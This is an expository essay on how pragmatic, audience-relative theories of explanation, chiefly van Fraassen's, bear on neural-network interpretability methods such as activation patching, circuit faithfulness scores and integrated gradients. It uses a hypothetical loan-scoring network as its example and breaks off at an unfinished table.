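# Pragmatic and audience-relative theories of explanation in neural network interpretability

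## What is there to explain about a neural network, and who asks?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Interpretability research tries to explain why such programs behave as they do. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1940s about what an explanation is. Some defend pragmatic theories, on which an explanation is an answer to a particular question from a particular audience and can only be judged as such. If they are right, the phrase "the explanation of this network" is incomplete without a question and an audience, much as "the distance from Paris" is incomplete without a second place.

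A hypothetical bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. The network receives five facts about each applicant (income, existing debts, months in the current job, missed payments and postcode) and outputs a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.20, including one applicant who scores 0.23. She wants to know why she was refused, and so do an engineer who maintains the network, an auditor the bank hired to look for discrimination, and a supervisor at the public authority that oversees banks. The bank also sends explanations of its network to an automated checker, a program that accepts, rejects or scores them by a fixed rule.

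### Having the weights is not having an explanation

In its simplest form the bank's network works in two steps:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

score = s(W₂h + b₂)

Here x is the list of five inputs. The tables W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, which, like the offsets b₁ and b₂, stay the same for every applicant. The list h holds the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each applicant. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and s squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Large language models stack many such blocks and combine them with attention, an operation that moves information between positions in a text, but they too use fixed weights to turn inputs into activations and activations into outputs.

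An engineer with a copy of the weights can reproduce the 0.23 to as many decimals as she likes. She can also change any number in the middle of the computation and run it again. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this position is odd by the standards of other sciences, because researchers have exact observations and perfectly repeatable experiments but still lack understanding. They describe the problem using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and for what purpose, which algorithm it uses, and how a physical device carries out the algorithm. For a neural network, researchers know essentially everything about the third level but still have to discover the goal and the algorithm.

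In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) trace the difficulty of understanding a network to the difficulty of compressing it. The code that defines and trains an image recogniser takes fewer than 100 lines, and students can understand it by reading it. Training then produces millions of weights that nobody knows how to summarise briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose, while nobody has managed to write such a list for Go. At the time, researchers could not shrink networks that classified a standard set of photographs much below 100,000 parameters, and people could not read the shrunken versions either. Researchers have since found readable structure inside far larger models, so the 2019 account is too pessimistic. But a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,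 2026), still describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

A compressed description explains a phenomenon only if it helps somebody understand it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but no easier to understand. This requirement introduces an audience, though it remains open whether the audience is part of the explanation itself or only of its delivery.

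### One refusal, a pattern of refusals, or the training behind them

The explanandum is the fact that an explanation has to account for. In the bank's case it could be the single score of 0.23. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls an explanation of one prediction "local" and an explanation of the whole model "global". Much of what people want to know falls between the two. The engineer may wonder about a general behaviour, such as why the network scores recent job-changers harshly across thousands of applications.

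Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use this difference to tell part of the field's history in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. As networks grew, many researchers asked why a model had made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, developed around the question of how a model solves a general class of problems. Researchers in the field still pursue both questions. Barez and colleagues distinguish work that looks for the components sufficient to reproduce a capability over a whole dataset from work that traces how a model reached its output for a single query.

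Someone who knows all of this can still ask why the network came to penalise job-changers. That question is about training, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI should put it first. They grant that explaining why a model did X on input Y helps companies with product assurance and compliance, but they think such an explanation is limited as science, because an account of the training process would apply to every model the process yields. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise observes that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms networks have learned, which leaves room for work on how and why those mechanisms form.

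Even an engineer who fully understands the hundred lines of training code cannot answer the bank's question from them alone, because the same code run on different lending records could have produced a network that ignores job changes. An explanation has to include the data. Some methods estimate which past loans matter by considering what would happen if one reshuffled the records and retrained. Others estimate how each record affected this particular model in its actual training run. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two, although the results can differ because examples that come late in training have more influence.

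*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) warns researchers in explainable AI (XAI) not to confuse explaining a network's prediction with explaining the thing in the world that it predicts. For example, asking why a network assigns a high risk of default to people who have just changed jobs is different from asking why such people default, and the network may be wrong about them.

### Terms for what happens inside

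A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to represent something. Barez and colleagues require the pattern to predict the presence of what it represents, and they also require that raising or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. People also use "feature" for the thing represented. If one pattern in the bank's network grows with the past default rate of the applicant's postcode, for example, "feature" can mean either the pattern or the default rate itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends distinguishing the internal vehicle (the pattern) from its content (what the pattern represents).

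A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers choose the parts, which may be features or whole architectural components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the earliest definition used features and that later work widened it. Even with coarse parts, there are many possible circuits to search. *MechRL* (2026) counts 144 attention heads and twelve other blocks, with roughly 32,000 connections among them, in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards.

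Researchers test a claim about a circuit by intervening. They change one part of the system, leave its other mechanisms alone, and see what follows. They usually do this with activation patching, which takes three runs. In the bank's case, the engineer first runs the refused application and records the score of 0.23. She then runs an application that differs only in its postcode and saves the activations. Finally, she reruns the refused application but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the second run. If the score drops to 0.18, that component carried much of the postcode's effect. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) treats the overwriting step as an intervention in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a calculus for reasoning about the effects of setting a variable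 to a chosen value.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. An attribution for the refused loan, for example, might put most of the weight on debts and missed payments. These scores take little compute and are popular for debugging, but they don't show how the network gets from the inputs to the output. Barez and colleagues also report that different attribution methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

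Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Researchers commonly measure a circuit's faithfulness by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this work, describes switching off a component by replacing its value with zero, an average or a value drawn from another input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and think it is too weak, because an explanation could produce all the right outputs through steps very different from the network's own. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires the intermediate steps to match.

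### Laws, causes and mechanisms

None of these methods settles what makes a finding explanatory. The modern debate on that question begins with Carl Hempel, whose "deductive-nomological" model treats an explanation as an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the argument's premises must be true, must logically entail what is being explained, and must include at least one law of nature without which the argument would fail. For example, an astronomer can derive Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. In Hempel's view, the derivation explains that position by showing that it was to be expected.

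The standard counterexample is a flagpole. One can derive the length of its shadow, H / tan θ, from its height H, the angle θ of the sun above the horizon, and the law that light travels in straight lines. This derivation seems to explain the shadow. But one can also use the same law to calculate the height from the shadow, and hardly anyone thinks that a shadow explains how tall a pole is. Both derivations satisfy Hempel's conditions. So does a sound argument that John Jones is not pregnant because he takes birth control pills and no man who takes them becomes pregnant, even though the pills are irrelevant.

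The engineer's full computation of the 0.23 resembles a Hempelian derivation, with the network's fixed formula in place of a law, and it has the same weakness as the flagpole example. Given the score and four of the inputs, the engineer may be able to work out the fifth, say the applicant's debts, but the score does not explain those debts.

Wesley Salmon and others concluded that an explanation of an event has to cite its causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. In Salmon's later theory, one explains an event by describing the physical processes and interactions that led up to it and those that make it up. The philosophers known as new mechanists developed the second kind of description, mainly for biology. They explain what a system does by describing its parts, what those parts do, and how they are organised to produce the system's behaviour. A physiologist, for example,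 explains a nerve impulse by the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this approach to deep learning, with neurons, layers and circuits as the candidate parts.

Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation of a mechanism needs, and the dispute matters for a neural network, where every detail is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) contrasts Carl Craver, who finds a model of the nerve impulse deficient because it omits the molecular workings of the channels, with critics who hold that leaving things out can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens proposes omitting whatever makes no difference to what is being explained. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, can omit the exact pattern of the cracks and the minute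 causes that shaped it. By that test, an explanation of why the score exceeded 0.20 might omit most of the bank's weights, while an explanation of why it was 0.2317 might omit far fewer.

### What the audience could change

Strevens's test makes the right amount of detail depend on what one wants explained, but not yet on who wants the explanation. The two are easy to confuse when real people ask for explanations.

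The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she could change before applying again. The engineer wants to know which component pushed the score up and whether it will misfire on other applications. The auditor wants to know whether the postcode stands in for ethnicity, which no single refusal can reveal. The supervisor asks whether the bank had an acceptable reason for refusing, and whether it understands its own system well enough to answer for it. When a program checks the explanation, whoever wrote its rule decided beforehand what would pass, for instance any circuit that keeps the score within 0.01 of the original when everything outside the circuit is switched off.

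Theorists of explanation agree that these parties need different things. A definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) begins "Given an audience", and Williams and colleagues separate explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists. Hempel and Salmon also accepted that an account of starlight bending near the sun may enlighten a physicist and baffle everyone else, and that people choose which facts they want explained. But they took these to be facts about the activity of explaining, and held that the core relation between an explanation and what it explains does not depend on who is listening. A theory can also tie explanation to useful goals without being pragmatic in the disputed sense. Hempel's model ties explanation to prediction, which is useful, but does not mention any particular listener.

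According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the real disagreement is about whether the audience's interests still help determine if a given fact explains the explanandum once the explanandum has been completely specified. Hempel, Salmon and most mechanists would say they don't, while Bas van Fraassen, whose theory treats explanations as answers to why-questions, seems to say they do.

Suppose the engineer's patching result is correct, and the feature that tracks postcodes raised the score from 0.18 to 0.23. The explanandum is that the network gave this application a score above 0.20. On the traditional view, the engineer's finding either explains that fact or doesn't, and if the applicant can't follow it, it needs to be presented better. A pragmatist can reply that the supervisor may follow every step and still have no answer, because she wanted a reason that could justify the refusal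 and the engineer gave her a cause. The traditionalist will say that the supervisor has changed the explanandum from the score to the bank's right to act on it. They disagree about whether such cases always involve a change of explanandum, or whether two people can ask about exactly the same fact and still need different facts to explain it.

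## What does it mean to say that an explanation answers a why-question?

Bas van Fraassen's theory is the best-known attempt to show that two people can ask about the same fact and need different facts in reply. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He argues that information is an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a woman is a daughter only in relation to her parents. Hempel had looked for a relation between a theory and a fact. Van Fraassen adds a third term, the context in which somebody asks, and spends most of his effort defining a why-question.

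### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

One of his examples is set in a power station, where a short circuit has bent a metal conductor. Somebody asks, "Why is this conductor warped?" These words do not yet fix a question, because the context has to supply three things:

- The topic, P, is the proposition that the questioner asks about, here that the conductor is warped.
- The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape.
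- The relevance relation, R, fixes what kind of fact may count as an answer.

Van Fraassen identifies the question with these three together: Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

*The Scientific Image*, the book this theory comes from, credits the point about contrasts to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson and illustrates it with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the question is why he, rather than somebody else, ate it. If it is on "apple", the question is why he chose that fruit over the others in the garden, and if it is on "eat", why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve untouched. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the question about eating but a poor one to the question about the apple, since any other fruit would have fed him too. According to *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, philosophers now commonly accept that most or all explanations involve contrasts. The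 bank engineer's patching experiment included one, because she compared the refused application with another that differed only in its postcode.

The relevance relation is more controversial. Someone investigating the conductor may want the events that led up to the damage, such as a worker closing a switch by mistake. Someone who already knows those events may want the standing condition that let them do damage, namely the earth's magnetic field. Van Fraassen calculates that a current of a million amps through a two-metre conductor in that field produces a force of 100 newtons, enough to give a half-kilogram conductor about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. A visitor who thinks the bend is deliberate may want to know its function in the power station. All three people can share a topic and contrast class and still need different facts.

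Van Fraassen borrows another case from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician gives the cause of death as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake and a town planner as tall shrubs at the corner. Van Fraassen denies that these answers together make up the full explanation, because the planner holds the state of the brakes fixed and asks what a clearer view would have changed, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and asks what better brakes would have changed. He argues that even an omniscient being, with all the information needed to answer any such question, would not have an explanation until it took an interest in one of them.

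### What an answer asserts

A direct answer gives just enough information to settle a question completely. For a why-question, it has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Van Fraassen calls A the core of the answer. Someone who gives this answer asserts that P and A are true and that every other member of X is false.

For van Fraassen, the word "because" signals only that A is relevant, meaning that A bears the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. It adds no further claim, such as that A made P happen. Suppose you ask him why he got up at seven. If he thinks you want the events leading up to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If he thinks you want his motive, he will say that he had no real reason. He may still mention the milkman, but not after a "because", even though the clatter woke him in both cases.

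This thin reading of "because" suits van Fraassen's wider philosophy. He holds that science aims at theories that fit everything observable, and he does not want explanation to commit anyone to hidden necessities in nature. If a questioner asks for causes, the answer has to cite the sort of fact that science counts as a cause, but explanation adds nothing of its own. Kitcher and Salmon object that R could then be anything at all. Peter Achinstein, who has a rival pragmatic theory, argues in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* (1984) that van Fraassen's theory is not genuinely pragmatic.

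### When a question arises, and when to reject it

A question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply. "Did you wear the black hat or the white one?" presupposes that you wore one of the two, and if you wore neither, you correct the question instead of answering it. From his definition of a direct answer, van Fraassen derives three presuppositions of a why-question:

1. The topic is true.
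2. No other member of the contrast class is true.
3. At least one proposition that bears the relevance relation to the topic and contrast class is true.

People usually have to decide whether to take up a question before they know whether all its presuppositions are true. Van Fraassen therefore introduces K, the body of theory and factual information that questioner and audience accept. A question arises in a context if K implies the first two presuppositions and does not imply that the third is false. So K must imply that the conductor warped and that it neither kept its shape nor took any other shape in the contrast class. K need not include the reason, or even guarantee that there is one.

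The loan applicant's questions can fail in each of these ways. If she asks why the bank refused her, but the refusal letter she opened was another customer's, the bank should correct her. It should also correct her if she asks why it refused her rather than her brother when it refused them both. If she asks what grudge the network had against her, an engineer who believes that networks have no grudges will reject the question, because K then implies that no fact of the requested kind exists.

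Hempel's theory has trouble with such rejections. Paresis, for example, strikes only people with untreated syphilis, and only a few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, the doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone in the son's country club also had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he got paresis rather than another member, the doctor has no answer. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, concludes that medical knowledge rules this question out. That conclusion is stronger than van Fraassen's definition warrants. Van Fraassen remarks that medical researchers hope to find the answer some day, so by his test the question does arise, even though nobody can answer it yet.

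Radioactive decay is a clearer case of rejection. Physics gives the probability that a uranium atom will decay within a certain time. Physicists who believe this theory is complete will reject the question of why an atom decayed at one moment rather than later. Whether a question is rejected changes with K. Newton's contemporaries thought his theory described gravity without explaining it, but later physicists stopped treating the missing explanation as a defect.

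### The tower and the shadow

The other old problem is that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length does not seem to explain the height of the pole. Van Fraassen attributes this asymmetry to the relevance relation. In the contexts people usually imagine, they want to know how something came about, and a shadow does not bring about a pole. If he is right, the shadow's length should explain the pole's height in at least some other contexts, and he tells a story to show that it can.

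A guest having tea on a terrace in France complains about the long shadow of a tower. His host, the Chevalier, replies that he built the tower in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and that the tower's height determines the length of its shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest the servants' account. The Chevalier had killed a maid he loved, and he vowed that at every sunset the shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. She explains the tower's height by the shadow it had to cast.

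According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that the Chevalier's desire for a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. Van Fraassen nearly grants this when he introduces the story, saying that the relevance relation shifts from one sort of producing cause to another, "the second being a person's desires". If so, both explanations run from cause to effect, and the story doesn't show that the direction of causation depends on who is asking.

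Another of his examples makes a more modest point more effectively. A father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The answer is impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting visitors, but it is what he needs if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

### Three tests of an answer

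An answer can be relevant and true and still be poor. Van Fraassen proposes three ways to judge how good an answer is, though he says he has "rather less confidence" in them than in the rest of the theory.

He begins with the probability of the answer, A. If K implies that A is false, he rejects A. Otherwise, he asks how probable K makes A.

The next criterion is favouring, the degree to which the answer A shifts probability towards the topic and away from its alternatives. Everyone in the conversation already knows that the topic is true, so its probability given the background knowledge K is 1 and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore uses only a part of K, written K(Q), which contains general theories and some of the known facts but nothing that reveals the outcome. He admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to select this part, and he leaves the choice to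 context.

If K(Q) and A together imply the topic and rule out all the alternatives, A is rated highest. Otherwise, one compares the odds of the topic against the alternatives before and after A is added to K(Q). Hansson had proposed a simpler rule, on which an answer is good if it makes the topic more probable than the average member of the contrast class. By that rule, taking vitamin C would explain recovery from a cold, since nearly everyone who takes it recovers within a week. But nearly everyone who doesn't take it also recovers within a week, so adding this answer barely changes the odds.

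Van Fraassen judges an answer mainly by whether it raises the topic's lowest odds against any alternative. In his example, the topic and nine alternatives each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090, but it lowers each alternative's to below 0.001. An answer can therefore explain the topic while making it less probable, because here the topic's odds against every alternative have risen.

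The same can happen with the loan. In an invented variant of the case, the bank can refuse an application, approve it or refer it to staff. It refuses this applicant, and someone answers her question with "a pay slip was missing". The probabilities below do not take into account that the bank refused her.

| Outcome | Before the answer | Given the missing pay slip | Odds of refusal against this outcome |
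|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.40 | 0.35 | |
| Approve | 0.40 | 0.05 | from 1:1 to 7:1 |
| Refer to staff | 0.20 | 0.60 | from 2:1 to about 0.6:1 |

The missing slip makes refusal slightly less probable. It is still a good answer if the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approved her, because it raises the odds of refusal against approval sevenfold. It is a bad answer if she asks why the bank refused her rather than referred her application to staff, because a missing slip usually leads to referral and so makes her refusal more puzzling. It also fails if she has both alternatives in mind, since the lowest odds of refusal against either one fall from 1:1 to about 0.6:1.

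Defenders of Hempel or Salmon can accept all of this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a contrast class only states more exactly what someone wants explained. If van Fraassen's theory makes explanation depend on the audience in a way they would dispute, it must do so through the relevance relation or the choice of K(Q).

A factor can also raise the probability of an outcome within every subgroup without raising it overall. In an example that van Fraassen takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, smoking makes no difference to the overall probability of heart disease. But it raises the probability from 1/8 to 1/6 among people who exercise, and from 3/4 to 1 among those who don't. The overall probability stays the same because the smokers in the example exercise more. Van Fraassen still counts smoking as favouring heart disease, because it raises the probability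 in both groups.

The last test compares an answer with its rivals. A rival may be more probable or favour the topic more. A rival C may also screen off the answer A from the topic P, which means that once C is known, A makes no further difference to the probability of P: Prob(P | C and A) = Prob(P | C). Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men, although the rates within each department were about the same. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. "Janet applied in history" therefore screens off "Janet is a woman" and explains her rejection better.

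Without two of van Fraassen's cautions, this test would give strange results for a neural network. The bank's network computes its score from the list of activations h, so h screens off all five inputs. The test would then rank a list of activations above the answer that an applicant's missed payments raised her score. The first caution is that a fact that screens off an answer counts against it only if that fact also answers the question, and activations are not the kind of fact the applicant asked for. The second is that in a deterministic process each earlier state may explain the outcome equally well, even though other states screen it off. Van Fraassen concludes only that if one answer screens off another, and not the other way round, it is better "in some respect".

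Van Fraassen has no formula for favouring and no way to weigh it against the probability that the answer is true, and he doubts that a single score would be worth having. He writes that his account of evaluation is "neither as complete nor as precise as one might wish", though he thinks the same of every other theory he knows. He doesn't regard this as fatal, because he thinks the structure of why-questions already deals with asymmetry and rejection. The gap matters more to anyone who hoped to rank explanations of a network with his theory, because ranking depends on the unfinished account of evaluation.

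### An early attempt to build on the theory

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, tried to turn the theory into a way of designing explanation methods for machine learning. They observed that designers usually choose a familiar format, such as a decision tree, and offer it to everyone. They proposed that the user first specify the relevance relation, that is, the kind of explanation wanted. The designer then either builds a program that produces such an explanation from the model and one of its inputs, or shows that no efficient program can.

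One of the two applications Naik and Turán describe concerns Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. Forensic experts may prefer arguments to probability calculations, and an existing algorithm translates the calculations into arguments for some of these networks. They concede that its formal rules for deciding which arguments win are not a particularly good match for how people argue.

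The other application concerns neural networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. An existing method, GNNExplainer, picks out a small part of the graph that carries much of the information about the network's output. Chemists already have formal languages for describing molecules, and Naik and Turán suggest using these to state what sort of pattern would count as an explanation. In ongoing experiments on artificial graphs, they adapted GNNExplainer for an imagined scientist interested in a graph's radius, roughly the distance from its most central point to the point farthest from it. The one result they show, for a graph with ten points, illustrates the idea. But no actual scientist supplied the relevance relation, and having one do so was supposed to be the new step.

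For simplicity, they also reduced the contrast class to "why this output and not something else", noting that the general version could be restored. This changes the result for the loan figures. If approval and referral count together as "something else", the missing pay slip lowers the odds of refusal from about 0.67:1 to 0.54:1. The method would therefore discard the missing pay slip, although it is a good answer for an applicant asking why the bank didn't approve her.

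## Where do contrast and relevance enter the methods used on networks?

Naik and Turán wanted users to specify the kind of explanation they need before anyone builds a method to produce it. Researchers who use existing methods already make that choice, often without mentioning it. A researcher has to pick a second input and a quantity to measure when patching activations, and a baseline to compare against when scoring a network's inputs. These choices fix a contrast class, and the type of method limits which facts can count as relevant.

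### Activation patching, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a question about landmarks:

1. Run the model on a clean input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The right continuation is "Paris".
2. Run it on an altered input, "The Colosseum is in", for which the right continuation is "Rome".
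3. Run the altered input again, but restore one component's activation to its value from step 1.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Paris", then repeat the third step for every other component.

The usual measure is a difference between logits. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it converts the scores into probabilities. If LD stands for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of restoring a component is

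effect = (LD after restoring − LD altered) / (LD clean − LD altered)

An effect of 0 means that restoring the component changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it brought back the whole preference for "Paris".

A researcher who uses this measure is asking why the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". The altered input narrows the question further. Both sentences name a famous building and call for a place, so a component that encodes only that a place should come next will have much the same activation in both runs, and restoring it will do almost nothing. Patching activations therefore holds fixed whatever the two inputs have in common, much as van Fraassen's town planner held the brakes fixed when he blamed the shrubs.

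The bank's engineer patched in the opposite direction, copying values from the altered application into the original run. Her experiment shows whether the score depends on a component, whereas Zhang and Nanda's shows whether the component is enough to restore the original answer. *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing both, since a component can be sufficient without being necessary.

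### Why "Mary" rather than "John"?

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave unfinished sentences about two people to GPT-2 small. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the model's choice of name to 26 of its 144 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, some steer attention away from "John", and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

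Wang and colleagues measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. But its average probability was only 49%, so about half the probability went to other words. The circuit is not meant to explain why the model produces a name at all. A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the difference between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage of the measure because they think such a head does not belong in a circuit for this task, however important it is to the model.

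Wang and colleagues' method of switching off heads narrows the question in the same way. They replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average preserves the information that a name should come next but not which name. When they switched off everything outside the circuit this way, the 26 heads retained 87% of the original logit difference.

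Even the model's success rate depends on the alternatives. In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let GPT-2 small generate its own continuation, and it was right 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. These tests used different sentences from the original study, so the choice of alternatives may not explain the whole gap. In the 0.7% of Wang's sentences where the model preferred "John", the question "why Mary rather than John?" does not arise, because its topic is false. Wang and colleagues included those sentences in their average, whereas Mueller and colleagues, for one of their two sets of tests, discarded every example that the model got wrong.

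### When a different alteration picks out different heads

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for important heads using different alterations. The table lists the heads they found to support the right name, as measured by the logit difference. In each label, the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero.

| Change to the sentence | Heads that supported "Mary" |
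|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 |
| "Mary" and the first "John" become random names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

Only head 9.9 appears in both rows, although all seven heads belong to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described. The first alteration keeps both names but changes which one is repeated, so it mostly reveals heads that track the repetition. The second reveals the name movers. Restoring an earlier head does little there, because the sentence no longer contains "Mary" for a later head to copy. A paper that reported only one row as "the heads responsible for the behaviour" would leave out most of the heads in the other row.

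The choice of measure also affects which heads are detected. Wang and colleagues had found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that make the right name less likely. Zhang and Nanda missed 11.10 when they changed the second "John" and measured the probability of "Mary" instead of the logit difference. In the altered sentence "Mary" already had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could not lower it by more than that. They counted a head only if its effect was two standard deviations from the average, which here meant below −0.027, and 11.10 reached only −0.022. The logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both heads when they used it.

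Some disagreements between methods are harder to explain by saying that the methods answer different questions. Researchers had often altered the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a key word. In GPT-2 XL, this had suggested that the model recalls facts mainly in its early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the word with a similar one, the peak no longer stood out. Across their settings, it was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

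A noised input has no correct answer of its own to serve as the alternative, as "Rome" does, so Zhang and Nanda had to take the alternative from their replacement experiment. They also found signs that noise damages the mechanism they wanted to study. On clean sentences, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to "Mary", but after noise they give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it gives them a reason to prefer replacement whichever question they want to answer.

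### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. They list six choices a tester has to make, including which parts to switch off, at which positions in the text, and what values to put in their place. Seven earlier papers had each made these choices differently. Under other reasonable settings, the 87% score for Wang's circuit rose above 100% or fell below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit alone prefers "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, and a score below 0% means it prefers "John".

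Part of this variation comes from asking different questions, as Miller and colleagues show with a tiny network that they understood completely because a compiler had written its weights. At each position in a text, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the signal on that connection with its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but setting the signal to zero removes the information, so the connection seems essential. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of inputs is defined only once someone has chosen how to switch parts off. For GPT-2, they advise replacing signals with zeros if the circuit should include the parts that determine that a name comes next, and with averages if one takes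 that for granted.

Other choices do not correspond to any difference in what a reader might want to know, so a pragmatist has no reason to defend the variation in scores they cause. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, instead of computing one percentage from the average logit differences, substantially raises the score for Wang's circuit. The score also rises with the number of sentences used to compute the replacement values. Scores varied widely between individual sentences, so a circuit that matches the model on average may still be a poor explanation of what the model did with a given sentence.

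### What the benchmarks have settled

*MIB* deals with the problem by fixing the altered input for every test example. Mueller and colleagues say openly that the altered input largely defines the task. If one replaces a name with a random name, they note, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. They score a circuit C against the full network N by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

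where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component switched off. They calculate f for circuits of increasing size and draw a curve through the results. The area under the curve is large if a method finds components that help the model do the task. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is small if the circuits behave like the full model, including its tendencies to get the task wrong. Earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both.

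*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark in which different entries did best on the two measures. A method that combined several others was best at finding helpful components. Another, which filtered out connections whose effect changed sign between samples, was especially good at matching the full model.

The benchmark's results do not show that its way of altering inputs is the right one. On Wang's task in GPT-2 small, a search method called edge attribution patching scored 0.03 with altered inputs and 0.29 with average activations, where 0 is perfect and a random circuit scores 0.75. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result partly because the final test also uses altered inputs. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check the answer directly. In that model,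 averages did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 for altered inputs on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gap is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that the large advantage of altered inputs on GPT-2 is partly due to the choice of test.

### Baselines do the same work in feature attribution

Integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, compares an input x with a baseline x′. One moves in a straight line from x′ to x and adds up how strongly the output F responds to each input along the way:

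IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). They divide this difference among the inputs, so they help explain why the network gave F(x) rather than F(x′).

Suppose, for simplicity, that the bank's score depended on only two inputs:

score = 0.05 + 0.004 × debts + 0.03 × missed payments

Debts are in thousands of euros. An applicant with debts of 30 and two missed payments scores 0.23. Because the formula is linear, each attribution is the input's weight times its distance from the baseline.

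| Baseline | Baseline score | Attribution to debts | Attribution to missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
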